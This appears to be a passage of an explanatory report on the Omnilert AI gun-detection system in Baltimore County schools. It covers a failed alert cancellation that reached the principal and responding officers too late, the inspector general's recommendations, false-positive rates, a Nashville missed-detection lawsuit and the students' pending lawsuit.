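The cancellation did not reach everyone who needed it. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Most staff received alerts and cancellations only for their information, while the central safety office decided what to do. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

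The reports then changed as they passed from person to person. Three people had dismissed a possible object in a camera image, but the responding officers received a report of a person with a weapon and had not seen the cancellation. A human correction has to replace the original alert everywhere it went, or people will keep acting on the mistake.

The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff receive training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that staff had received the original in-person training, because the school system had no attendance records.

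#### How often the alerts are wrong

Between November 2023 and November 2025, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software had flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than four would require police. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives, but as Matthews points out, some were replica guns or objects that justified a closer look.

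These figures show that human review usually removes false alarms before they do harm. But if staff handle hundreds of harmless alerts, even a rare failure to pass on a cancellation can eventually send armed officers to the wrong person.

A school could raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, but it might then miss more real guns. In another lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert failed to detect the shooter's handgun. The suit cites limits such as camera placement, lighting and distance, so if the allegation is true, missing information may explain the failure better than a surface cue. A Pennsylvania high school switched off a different AI weapons detector, Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

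The Baltimore County students filed their lawsuit on November 17, 2026, against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page, the students are seeking damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
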